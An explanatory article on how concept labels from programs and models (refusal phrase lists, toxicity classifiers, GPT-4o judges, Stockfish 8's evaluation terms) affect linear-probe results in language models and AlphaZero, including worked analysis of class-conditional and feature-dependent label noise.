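# Concept labels made by models and programs in language-model probing, compared with chess-engine labels

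## How does a program's verdict become a concept label?

Probing tests what information a neural network carries about its input. A researcher picks a concept such as truthfulness, toxicity or sentiment, collects texts that have it and texts that lack it, runs them through the network, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the network's internal numbers. This usually takes thousands of labels, and people label slowly, so researchers often get the labels from another program, such as a keyword list, a toxicity classifier or a second language model. Researchers who studied chess-playing networks likewise took labels from Stockfish, a chess engine with a hand-written formula for scoring positions. In both fields, the small classifier learns to predict a program's verdict, which may not match the concept.

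### Activations, probes and scores

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector, a list of numbers called activations, based on that token and the ones before it. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers per token.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a label from these numbers, and the network that supplies them is the probed model. Probes are usually linear. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, a linear probe has the form

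$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that training adjusts, and $g$ does nothing if the label is a number and turns the result into probabilities if the label is a class. The simplicity is deliberate. A complicated probe might work the concept out for itself from scraps in the activations, while a weighted sum can do little more than read off what is already there.

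Training fits $W$ and $b$ on one part of the labelled examples, and the score comes from another part, the held-out test set. A high score means that the label is decodable from the activations, but the probed model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues point out that a layer can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

For yes-or-no labels, the score is often accuracy or AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, which is convenient, but a probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak detector at a given threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's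 answer could have serious consequences. Their preferred design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on development data. But on the test data, with the threshold set so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, their best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes ones.

When the label is a number, the usual score is $r^2$. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used it to probe AlphaZero, DeepMind's network that learned chess by playing against itself. With $c_m$ for the true label of test example $m$, $\hat{c}_m$ for the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ for the average label,

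$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. On held-out data, $r^2$ can fall below zero.

These scores mean little on their own, because a probe trained on something far cruder, even the activations of a randomised network, can sometimes score nearly as well. Training such a probe gives a baseline for comparison. A probe can also memorise its examples, and retraining it on randomly assigned labels shows how much of the score memorising could explain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews both checks. The second comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which subtracts the random-label accuracy from the real one and calls the difference selectivity. In its tests on parts of speech, linear probes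 had higher selectivity than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

### The label as the output of a function

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any user-chosen function from the network's input to a number. For AlphaZero, the input is a chess position. One of their functions returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Another is mobility, a term in Stockfish's evaluation that scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's, using a method the engine's designers chose.

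The definition carries over to text almost unchanged, with a string as input and a number or a class as output. The Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1, so it is the same type of function as mobility. A researcher who wants a yes-or-no label has to choose a cut-off score, which becomes part of the function.

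This definition doesn't require the function to be correct. The probe is trained on activations paired with the function's outputs, and only those outputs define the concept for it.

### Who or what assigns the label

Belinkov complained in 2021 that probing restricted researchers to existing annotated datasets, which were often only in English and covered a limited set of properties. Using an automatic labeler (a labeler is whatever assigns the labels, human or machine) removes that restriction. Automatic labelers vary a good deal in how explicit their rules are.

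The bishop-pair function is an exact rule, so anyone who reads it can work out every label in advance. Because the rule defines the concept, its labels contain no errors, and a low probe score can't be blamed on them. In language-model research, labels like these come mostly from artificial data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) and for bracket depth in nested brackets. Accuracy was at least 99.97% on both tasks, while control probes on shuffled labels did no better than guessing from position alone, about 50% for parity and 24% for bracket depth. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses training text from a synthetic grammar, so the experimenters know the hidden structure behind every sentence.

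A heuristic program also has a rule that people can read, but the rule only approximates the concept. Examples include engine terms like mobility and keyword lists for detecting refusals, which are replies in which a model declines a request. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) prints its full list of about twenty phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with one of them. The list also contains "I don't", so a reader can see without running the program that it would count a reply opening with "I don't see why not" as a refusal.

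A small comparison in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) shows how much such a rule can miss. The experimenters labelled 50 replies to harmful instructions by hand, then tried two automatic labelers on the same replies.

| Labeler | All replies | Replies that complied | Replies that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 68% | 100% | 36% |
| Safety classifier | 86% | 88% | 84% |

The phrase list produced no false positives but missed nearly two thirds of the refusals. The figures imply 25 replies of each kind, so a single reply changes a percentage by four points. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the small sample doesn't explain a gap as wide as 36% to 84%.

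The safety classifier in that comparison learned its weights from examples that people annotated. It did better than the phrase list but is harder to inspect. The phrase list missed refusals that used other wording, whereas the classifier's seven mistakes have no obvious cause, and finding a pattern would require collecting many more of them.

A researcher can write a concept's definition in plain English and prompt a general-purpose language model (a judge model) to apply it. The labels then depend on how the model interprets the definition, and the model's maker may have published neither weights nor training data. One could still argue for placing judge models higher in the order, since the written definition makes them look more open than a trained classifier. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale.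 They discarded conversations with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, then checked subsets by hand and found high consistency with the automatic labels. They filtered the evaluation data in the same way, so their probes' scores measure performance on clear cases.

Labels that the generating instruction fixes in advance are the least open of all. If someone tells a model to write an angry letter, the letter is labeled "angry" without anyone having to read it. Barez and colleagues describe an example from LatentQA, a method that trains a model to answer questions about activations. Its researchers take activations from a prompt that asks for a reply with a touch of "triumphant hubris", and pair them with the answer that the assistant will sound self-assured. The label records the request, which the activations may not match. Instructions can also leave traces in the text. When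 McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They had to split the writing into steps, and they discarded samples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

### Concept, construct and instrument

Saying that a labeler was wrong can mean several things, which the social sciences have terms to distinguish. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to the evaluation of AI systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same scheme with slightly handier terms. The concept is the broad and often contested idea that people care about. The construct is an explicit definition of the concept that specifies what to measure. The instrument is what applies that definition to cases, such as a classifier, a set of annotation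 guidelines or a scoring rule.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. The concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To get a construct, a researcher picks particular groups and lists linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The instrument might be a team of sociolinguists with a manual, or a classifier.

Errors can enter at each step. If the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the construct is too narrow, and even a flawless annotator will produce wrong labels. The instrument can also fail to apply a sound definition, as with the phrase list that missed 64% of refusals. An instrument that works on one kind of text can fail on another, which is why Wallach and colleagues want validity checked again for every new use. More annotators or a better model can repair the instrument but not a bad definition.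 Abstract concepts also have no universally agreed answer key, so even a careful set of human labels is one more instrument.

### One pipeline from start to finish

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and documented nearly every step in producing the labels.

The team first drafted a definition of the construct, ambition. They then had a language model generate examples without showing it the draft, and labelled those examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. When their intuition relied on something missing from the draft, they added it. After two or three rounds, they had defined ambition as a character's desire to reach a goal, higher status or a result through effort, skill or courage.

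The team then cut 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from old books in Project Gutenberg to use as templates. One instance of GPT-4o wrote a sentence that followed a template's structure and made the concept obvious, and another wrote one with the same structure and no trace of the concept or its opposite. For example, one template was a line in which a Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something. The positive sentence based on it was "'I aim to reach a million followers this year,' announced Jake confidently," and the negative sentence was "'I need the followers to see this,' posted Sarah with certainty." The two sentences share a template to keep a probe from telling the classes apart by sentence structure.

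At this point the instruction alone determined the labels, and the team did not trust them. They gave GPT-4o the definition in a separate prompt, had it relabel every sentence as 1 or 0, and refined that prompt until GPT-4o's labels were more than 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labelled examples.

| Concept | Annotators | Hand-labelled examples used | Accuracy of the prompted classifier | Sentences in the final dataset |
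|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 4 | 360 | 98% | 11,854 |
| Envy | 4 | 471 | 93% | 15,350 |
| Investigation | 1 | 500 | 92% | 8,296 |
| Democracy | 1 | 600 | 92% | 10,270 |

These accuracies are probably slightly too high. The team used the same hand-labelled examples to refine the prompt and to score it. They had also dropped the ambition and envy examples on which the four annotators were split or unsure (37 of 397 and 29 of 500), so the classifier was not tested on the hardest cases. Only one annotator labelled the investigation and democracy examples, so the team could not measure disagreement between annotators. The annotators were students, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some examples were quite subjective and that they do not know how much error this introduced.

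Finally, the team kept only pairs whose two sentences had opposite labels, and removed pairs that named the concept outright, such as those containing a word built on "ambit" or "aspir". They ran the remaining sentences through seven open models and trained linear probes at every layer, using 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, probes on the last token's activations reached 91% for ambition, 90% for investigation, 96% for democracy and 95% for envy.

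The same prompted classifier produced the training and test labels, so these percentages measure agreement with GPT-4o. For investigation, the classifier differed from the human annotator on 8% of examples, and the probe differed from the classifier on 10%. The results do not show how much these errors overlap.

As controls, the team trained probes on randomised labels or on randomised input text and tested them on the original test set. Accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. Abdelwahab and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes do not learn the concepts by themselves, but the random-label result seems weak support for that. A probe trained on random labels should score about 50% against real labels however much it memorised. Hewitt and Liang's control is stricter because its test labels follow the same random assignment as its training labels, so a probe that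 memorises can score well. The team's compression test is more informative. They compressed the activations until the ambition probe had only 40 parameters, which leaves little room for memorising, and the probe still reached 78% accuracy at layer 15.

Another result casts doubt on whether the paired sentences differ only in the concept. The team averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to individual tokens before any layer has processed them, and a probe on that average identified ambition with 87% accuracy. The average contains no word order or context, so vocabulary alone separates most of the positive sentences from the negative ones. This may be because ambition has its own vocabulary, or because GPT-4o uses certain words when asked to make ambition obvious. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, describes a control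 for labels that amount to a difference between two sets of texts, which is comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also had a language model write 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long, with the concept in only two sentences. In Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe's average output on last-token activations rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and dropped back afterwards, while a probe on the running average of all tokens did not show this pattern. The model's processing of context therefore contributes something that a bag of words cannot. But these stories were also machine-written, and the same prompted classifier was used to choose which to keep.

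## What did Stockfish's labels reveal and hide in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero never trained on human games. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated whether human chess concepts had formed inside it anyway. They took many of their concept labels from Stockfish 8.

### The evaluation terms

A chess engine has two main parts. The evaluation function scores one position as it stands. The search plays out possible continuations and applies the evaluation function to the positions it reaches. In Stockfish 8, the evaluation function combines hand-written terms, each covering one aspect of the position.

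| Evaluation term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | Preset piece values, which change with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for a pair of bishops |
| Mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces attacking squares near the king, pawn shelter and similar factors |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawn advances that would attack a more valuable piece, and so on |
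| Passed pawns | Pawns with no opposing pawn in their way, with a larger bonus nearer promotion |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of a player's own half |
| Total | All the terms together |

Many of Stockfish's labels mix fact with judgement. Whether pawns shelter a king is a fact about the board, but a programmer decided how many points to deduct for a missing pawn.

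Stockfish 8 exposes 13 terms, five of which each score one type of piece. With separate versions for White, Black and the difference between them, and for the middlegame, the endgame and a blend of the two, they make 93 functions. McGrath and colleagues concentrated on the blended difference, which Stockfish uses to score a position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which uses the same functions to study the engine Leela Chess Zero, reports that the endgame versions of the queen and space terms are zero in every position, so a probe can learn nothing from those six functions.

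The team also wrote 116 functions of its own. Most check plain facts, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that was already old, because it had been AlphaZero's opponent in a well-known series of matches. *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Sadler and Regan, had described how the two engines' play differed, and the team wanted to compare its results with the book's observations. A much newer version would not have helped for long, because Stockfish's developers made a small neural network the main evaluation in 2020 and deleted the hand-written formula in 2023, as Sandmann and colleagues recount. Nobody had checked that version 8's king-safety term was the best available measure of king safety.

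### The regression and its controls

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network during a million training steps and fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved copy. For a numerical concept, the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

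where $z_n$ is the vector of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the value of the evaluation term. The first part is the average squared error. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and charges the probe for them at a rate $\lambda$, which the team tuned on separate validation positions. This charge pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe is sparse: it has to make its prediction from a small share of the activations. Without some such restriction, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily overfit.

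The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human play. After removing duplicates, the team sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. Every copy of the network received positions from the same fixed collection, so a change in score between copies reflects a change in the network.

The study used two controls. One trained the probe on AlphaZero's input, the encoded board, to measure how much of a concept is readable before the network computes anything. The other replaced the concept labels with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. In the journal version, published in 2022, McGrath and colleagues report that probes for random labels scored zero everywhere, and they add a third baseline, the network with its initial random weights.

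These controls test the probe and the network, but not the labeler. If Stockfish's formula is consistently wrong about some type of position, a probe that reproduces the error gets a higher score, and none of the baselines would reveal the problem.

### Total score, material and threats

Stockfish's total score was surprisingly easy to predict from AlphaZero's activations. $r^2$ was very low early in training, began to climb after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps on exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Although AlphaZero trained without human games or Stockfish's formula, a weighted sum of its activations could reproduce most of the variation in Stockfish's score.

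After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score, which adjusts for the position, became less predictable from the later layers. (The 2021 preprint is inconsistent about which of two plots shows material and which shows imbalance, but it reports the drop for both.) The team also used its own plain count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The difference between the two sides on this count became more predictable with depth. Two labels called "material" therefore gave different results for the same network.

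McGrath and colleagues connect the drop to the observation in *Game Changer* that AlphaZero treats material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. They also suggest that later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or recoded it in a nonlinear form. In another experiment, they used six Stockfish terms to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Imbalance got a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing to the prediction, which gives some support to the idea that the two programs value imbalances differently.

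But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) found that concepts also became harder for probes to detect in the deeper layers of another chess network, even though no engine had supplied the labels. The concepts came from STS, a collection of chess positions grouped by theme. All three types of probe tested, including a small nonlinear network, showed this decline. The drop in AlphaZero therefore can't be attributed to Stockfish's formula without further evidence.

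"Threats" scored low throughout, although narrower concepts of the same kind scored high, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. The threats score rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. This is possibly because AlphaZero was starting to represent threats in a less crude way than the formula does, but the fall alone doesn't establish that.

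### Why a low score is ambiguous

If a probe for "threats" does badly, AlphaZero may not compute threats at all, or it may compute them but weight them differently from Stockfish. It may also contain all the information needed to calculate Stockfish's threats term, but in a form that this probe can't read.

The evidence suggests that AlphaZero does have a concept of threats. Scores were high for queen captures and mating threats. McGrath and colleagues also found evidence without using labels, by decomposing each layer's activations into a few dozen recurring patterns and looking at what the patterns corresponded to on the board. One pattern in the third layer tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which is useful for working out threats.

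Different valuation is a less complete explanation than it looks. Suppose an evaluation term is a weighted sum of parts $t_k$, such as undefended pieces and dangerous pawn advances, and that a linear probe can read each part, so that $t_k = w_k^\top z + b_k$. If the engine gives the parts weights $a_k$, then

$$\sum_k a_k t_k = \Big(\sum_k a_k w_k\Big)^\top z + \sum_k a_k b_k$$

which is again a linear function of the activations. A linear probe could recover Stockfish's weighting no matter how AlphaZero weighs the parts. Different valuation can lower the score only if the network has already merged the parts by the layer in question, or if the combined formula needs more nonzero weights than the sparsity charge allows.

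The sparsity penalty could well affect the scores here. McGrath and colleagues give the example of 64 activations, one per square, that light up on the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured. These activations fully encode whether the queen can be captured, but it may stand on any square, and a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where captures are most common. The probe's design would then keep $r^2$ below 1. Concepts involving pawns were disproportionately likely to score low, and the team suspects the same cause, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

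Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a linear probe's score can fall even when the information is still there. They trained a network to compress a 768-number description of the board into 32 numbers and then restore it, which it did almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, even though the restored board showed that they carried this information. A small neural-network probe followed the true trend better. Pálsson and Björnsson call the set-up somewhat contrived, and 32 numbers leave far less room than AlphaZero's 16,384.

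When exact rules produce the labels, labeling errors can't explain a weak probe result. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the AlphaZero method on small boards with four concepts that a program can decide without judgement. One network, on a four-by-five board, learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result there, yet the probe found only a weak representation of whether the player was in check. They attribute this to the smaller share of moves that are legal on such a board, but the network may also represent check in a form that the probe can't read.

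A high probe score is also weak evidence of how much the network needs a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson found that probes of Stockfish's neural network detected a bishop-pair advantage and a knight-pair advantage with nearly identical accuracy. When they retrained the network without positions showing the bishop-pair advantage, it lost about 22 Elo points of playing strength, compared with about 10 when they removed the knight-pair positions instead.

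### Positions where the probe was most wrong

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions on which their probe for the total score did worst. They took the probe for layer 10 of the fully trained network, where predictions were good, and computed the squared error for every test position:

$$\varepsilon_n = (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2$$

$c_n$ is Stockfish's score and $\hat{c}_n$ is the probe's prediction. "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" examines the positions with errors beyond the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

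The explanation is that the two engines divide the work between evaluation and search differently. If Black has just taken White's queen and White can take Black's in return, a formula that counts the pieces at that moment puts White a queen behind, although the next move will restore the balance. This does little harm in play, because Stockfish's search looks further ahead during a sequence of captures and applies the formula after the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search stops its simulations at a fixed depth, which can fall in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture.

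The researchers made the labels by running Stockfish's evaluation formula without its search. The labels match the formula's output, but in these positions that output is a poor guide to who stands better. The probe's predictions were closer to the truth, yet they counted as its worst errors because they were scored against the labels. To get a perfect $r^2$, a probe would have had to reproduce the labels' mistakes.

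Twelve positions are not many, and the team found the common feature by looking at them afterwards. The paper doesn't give the share of ordinary test positions in which Black's queen can be taken, but even if it were as high as one in five, all twelve would have this feature by chance only about four times in a billion. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and saved network that the team tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff, so they weren't searching for a striking case. The outliers' activations were also close together, which would be odd for unrelated failures.

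The outliers don't show how common such errors are. McGrath and colleagues think this case is probably exceptional and that many prediction errors are simply failures of the probe. They already had an exact function for "can capture the queen", so one could check whether its output predicts the probe's error across all 30,000 test positions. That would show whether the blind spot affects only a few extreme cases or accounts for a noticeable part of the missing $r^2$.

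The result also makes the high score harder to interpret. If the probe counts a capture in White's favour that Stockfish's formula ignores, it may be detecting AlphaZero's own evaluation of the position, which is usually close to Stockfish's total. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a network may contain something that only correlates with the human concept, and that a held-out test can't distinguish the two if they are also correlated in the test data.

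### Other versions, other labelers

McGrath and colleagues treated Stockfish 8's terms as ground truth for their experiment, but wrote that the choice "is in itself arbitrary", because engines differ from one another and so do versions of Stockfish. They added that no grandmaster's judgement is identical to Stockfish's formula.

Sandmann and colleagues reply to this worry that they use the terms as readable functions of the position, not as an authority on chess, so the engine's strength doesn't matter. This is a good defence of a narrow claim, such as that AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish 8's king-safety term, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on how good the term is. The defence fails when the conclusion is about king safety itself rather than Stockfish 8's term for it.

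Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used Stockfish 14.1, which had both a hand-written formula and a neural network for evaluating positions. The formula differed from version 8's. It had a term called "winnable", which reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win and isn't among the 13 terms that McGrath and colleagues used. Pálsson and Björnsson scored 100,000 positions with both the formula and the network, and estimated how much each hand-written term contributed to explaining each evaluation, in units of $r^2$.

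| Hand-written term | Contribution to the hand-written score | Contribution to the neural score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 |

According to the paper, all the terms together explain less than half of the variation in the neural score. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, where all the contributions to that score add up to about 0.75. By either figure, the engine's two evaluations differ considerably.

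King safety lost more than three quarters of its contribution, and probes for it on the network's activations also did poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson still concluded that the network takes king safety into account, after looking at positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage. The hand-written formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, and the network judged the attack more realistically. The network also recognised forks and other threats without search, while the older formula needed search to find them. This is the same division of labour that was behind the queen captures, in a different network and a later version of Stockfish. The evidence is weaker than the table because it comes from reading selected positions by hand, and Pálsson and Björnsson don't say how many fitted the pattern.

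A cleaner comparison would train the same AlphaZero probes on king-safety labels from several engines, but none of these later studies does that. The nearest comparison comes from the board game Go. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) applied two kinds of labeler to the same two networks. One used rules to detect patterns on the board, such as a wall, defined as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row. The other checked whether a human reviewer's comment on the move contained a Go term.

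Probes for the board patterns reached an average AUROC of 0.96 in one network and 0.98 in the other, while probes for words in the comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70. Some of that gap reflects different concepts, since the word list included vague terms that had no written rule. But "wall", "eye" and "cut" appear in both sets, and as comment words they scored only between 0.64 and 0.74. Reviewers often leave out the obvious, and they also mention things that never happened in the game. The comment labels therefore record what a reviewer found worth mentioning rather than what is on the board.

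The labeler also affected where concepts seemed to be, with probes reading board patterns best in early layers and comment words best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe more abstract ideas. That seems plausible, but the mixture of concepts makes it hard to separate the effect of abstraction from that of the labeler.

Some recent chess work uses no engine judgements in its labels. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They wrote 172 exact yes-or-no rules for concepts such as a threat to a particular piece, and used an engine only to judge the quality of moves. Then they selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. On a large set of these, it chose the best move 14%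 of the time in the lowest rating band and 89% in the highest. Probes for the concepts averaged about 96% accuracy, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by little more than half a percentage point across ratings. Because the labels are exact, we can say with some confidence that the information is in the network at every rating, even though the network often blunders.

### Claims to test on other labelers

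The chess results suggest some predictions that researchers could test on any labeler, including one for text.

- A program taken out of a larger system will make errors that cluster on the cases some other part of the system used to handle. Similarly, a refusal detector that reads only the opening of a reply should fail mostly on replies that start helpfully and refuse later. Errors spread evenly over all kinds of reply would count against this.
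- When a broad label scores low, its narrower parts will often score higher. For toxicity, the parts might be insults, slurs and threats of violence. If the same kind of probe reads all of them well, the network doesn't lack the ingredients, and the way the labeler combines them becomes the first thing to check.
- A second labeler for the same concept, applied to the same texts and activations, will change the score and sometimes the best layer. A claim that a model represents sentiment "in layer 15" should hold up under such a swap.
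- As a model becomes better than its labeler at the task, agreement will fall on the examples that the labeler gets wrong. Testing this takes several saved copies of the model and a set of gold labels, because the labeler's own answers would make the improvement look like a loss.

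## How do label errors change what a probe learns?

Two equally accurate labelers can produce different probes if one's errors fall at random within each class and the other's are concentrated in texts that share some feature. A little algebra shows the difference for one simple type of probe.

### Errors that depend only on the true class

The direction of a difference-of-means probe is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples. A new text's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Researchers use this probe in practice, and *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of true and false statements, found it about as accurate as logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. On medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register,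 Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.724 for difference of means and 0.721 for logistic regression.

Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation of the texts that truly have the concept and $\mu_0$ the mean of those that lack it. Let $p$ be the fraction of texts labelled positive that truly have the concept, and $q$ the fraction of texts labelled negative that truly have it. A perfect labeler has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

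If errors depend only on the true class, the positives that the labeler missed are a random sample of all positives, so their mean is also $\mu_1$. In the same way, the negatives that it wrongly flagged have mean $\mu_0$. The two averages that the probe computes are then mixtures:

$$m_+ = p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0, \qquad m_- = q\,\mu_1 + (1-q)\,\mu_0$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$m_+ - m_- = (p - q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

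The learned direction is shorter than the correct one but points the same way. Suppose half the texts are toxic, and the labeler misses 10% of those and flags 20% of the harmless ones. Then the toxic share is about 82% among flagged texts ($p$) and 11% among unflagged texts ($q$), and the learned direction is $p - q$, or about 71%, as long as the correct one. Length doesn't affect how a probe ranks texts, so this probe ranks them the same way as one trained on perfect labels. The direction reverses only if $p$ is less than $q$, which happens only when the labeler is worse than chance.

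This holds for averages over unlimited data. In a finite sample, the averages also vary by chance, and that variation doesn't shrink with the difference. To keep the same precision, a researcher needs roughly $1/(p-q)^2$ times as many examples, or twice as many here.

### Errors that follow a feature

Now suppose the labeler tends to flag harmless texts as toxic when they mention a social group, as some real toxicity classifiers do. Let $t$ be 1 for a toxic text and −1 for a harmless one. Let $s$ be 1 if the text contains an identity term, such as "Muslim" or "gay", and 0 if it doesn't. Assume $t$ and $s$ are independent and each takes its two values equally often. For simplicity, let the activations be the pair $(t, s)$.

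The labeler marks every toxic text, plus 40% of the harmless texts that contain an identity term. Out of 100 texts, it marks the 50 toxic ones and 10 harmless ones. Of these 60 marked texts, 35 contain an identity term, so the average of the 60 is (0.67, 0.58). The other 40 are all harmless and 15 of them contain an identity term, so their average is (−1, 0.375). The difference between the two averages is about (1.67, 0.21).

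| Labels | Labeler's accuracy | Learned direction $(t, s)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | (2, 0) |
| 10 harmless texts in 100 flagged at random | 90% | (1.67, 0) |
| 10 harmless texts in 100 flagged, all with an identity term | 90% | (1.67, 0.21) |

The labeler is 90% accurate in both noisy cases, so its accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Only the systematic errors cause the probe to put weight on identity terms.

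A weight of 0.21 causes no problem in this simple example, because every toxic text still scores above every harmless one. But real activations scatter around their group's average, and an identity term may shift them further than toxicity does. The next table adds normally distributed scatter with a standard deviation of 1 to both numbers and puts the threshold halfway between the averages of the two labelled groups. Toxicity shifts the activations by 2 units, and the last two columns differ in how far an identity term shifts them. Each cell gives the share of texts that the probe gets wrong.

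| Texts | Perfect labels | Random errors | Systematic errors, shift of 1 | Systematic errors, shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity term | 16% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| Harmless, identity term | 16% | 20% | 22% | 57% |
| Toxic, no identity term | 16% | 12% | 14% | 43% |
| Toxic, identity term | 16% | 12% | 11% | 2% |

The bias is hard to see when the shift is small. When the shift is large, the probe does worse than its labeler. It flags 57% of the harmless texts that contain an identity term, compared with 40% for the labeler, and misses 43% of the toxic texts that don't contain one, while the labeler missed none. A larger shift increases the bias in two ways, because the probe learns a larger weight and then multiplies that weight by the shift when it scores a new text. At a shift of 4 units, an identity term raises the score by the same amount as toxicity does.

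Part of this comes from the choice of probe. A difference of means ignores how widely each number varies within the labelled groups. *The Geometry of Truth* also describes a version that uses the covariance of the data to correct for this. In the 4-unit case, the correction reduces the effect of an identity term to two fifths of the effect of toxicity.

### What theory guarantees about ranking and thresholds

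*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines the main types of label noise. Noise is class-conditional if nothing about an example except its true class affects its chance of a wrong label. It is symmetric if every class also has the same error rate. It is instance-dependent if the chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself, as with the identity terms.

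The strongest results are for symmetric noise. In *An Average Classification Algorithm*, Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) study a close relative of the difference-of-means probe and prove that flipping a share $\sigma$ of the labels multiplies its direction by $1 - 2\sigma$. They also prove that the linear loss, which this classifier minimises, is essentially the only convex loss that is robust to symmetric noise. Logistic regression lacks this robustness, and they describe a construction by Long and Servedio, using only three points in a plane, in which even a very low rate of symmetric noise reduces methods like logistic regression to guessing.

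Even outside that worst case, a logistic probe can fit wrong labels. With 4,096 activations as inputs and no more than 4,096 training examples, it can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly. A penalty on the weights, like the one in the AlphaZero probes, limits this.

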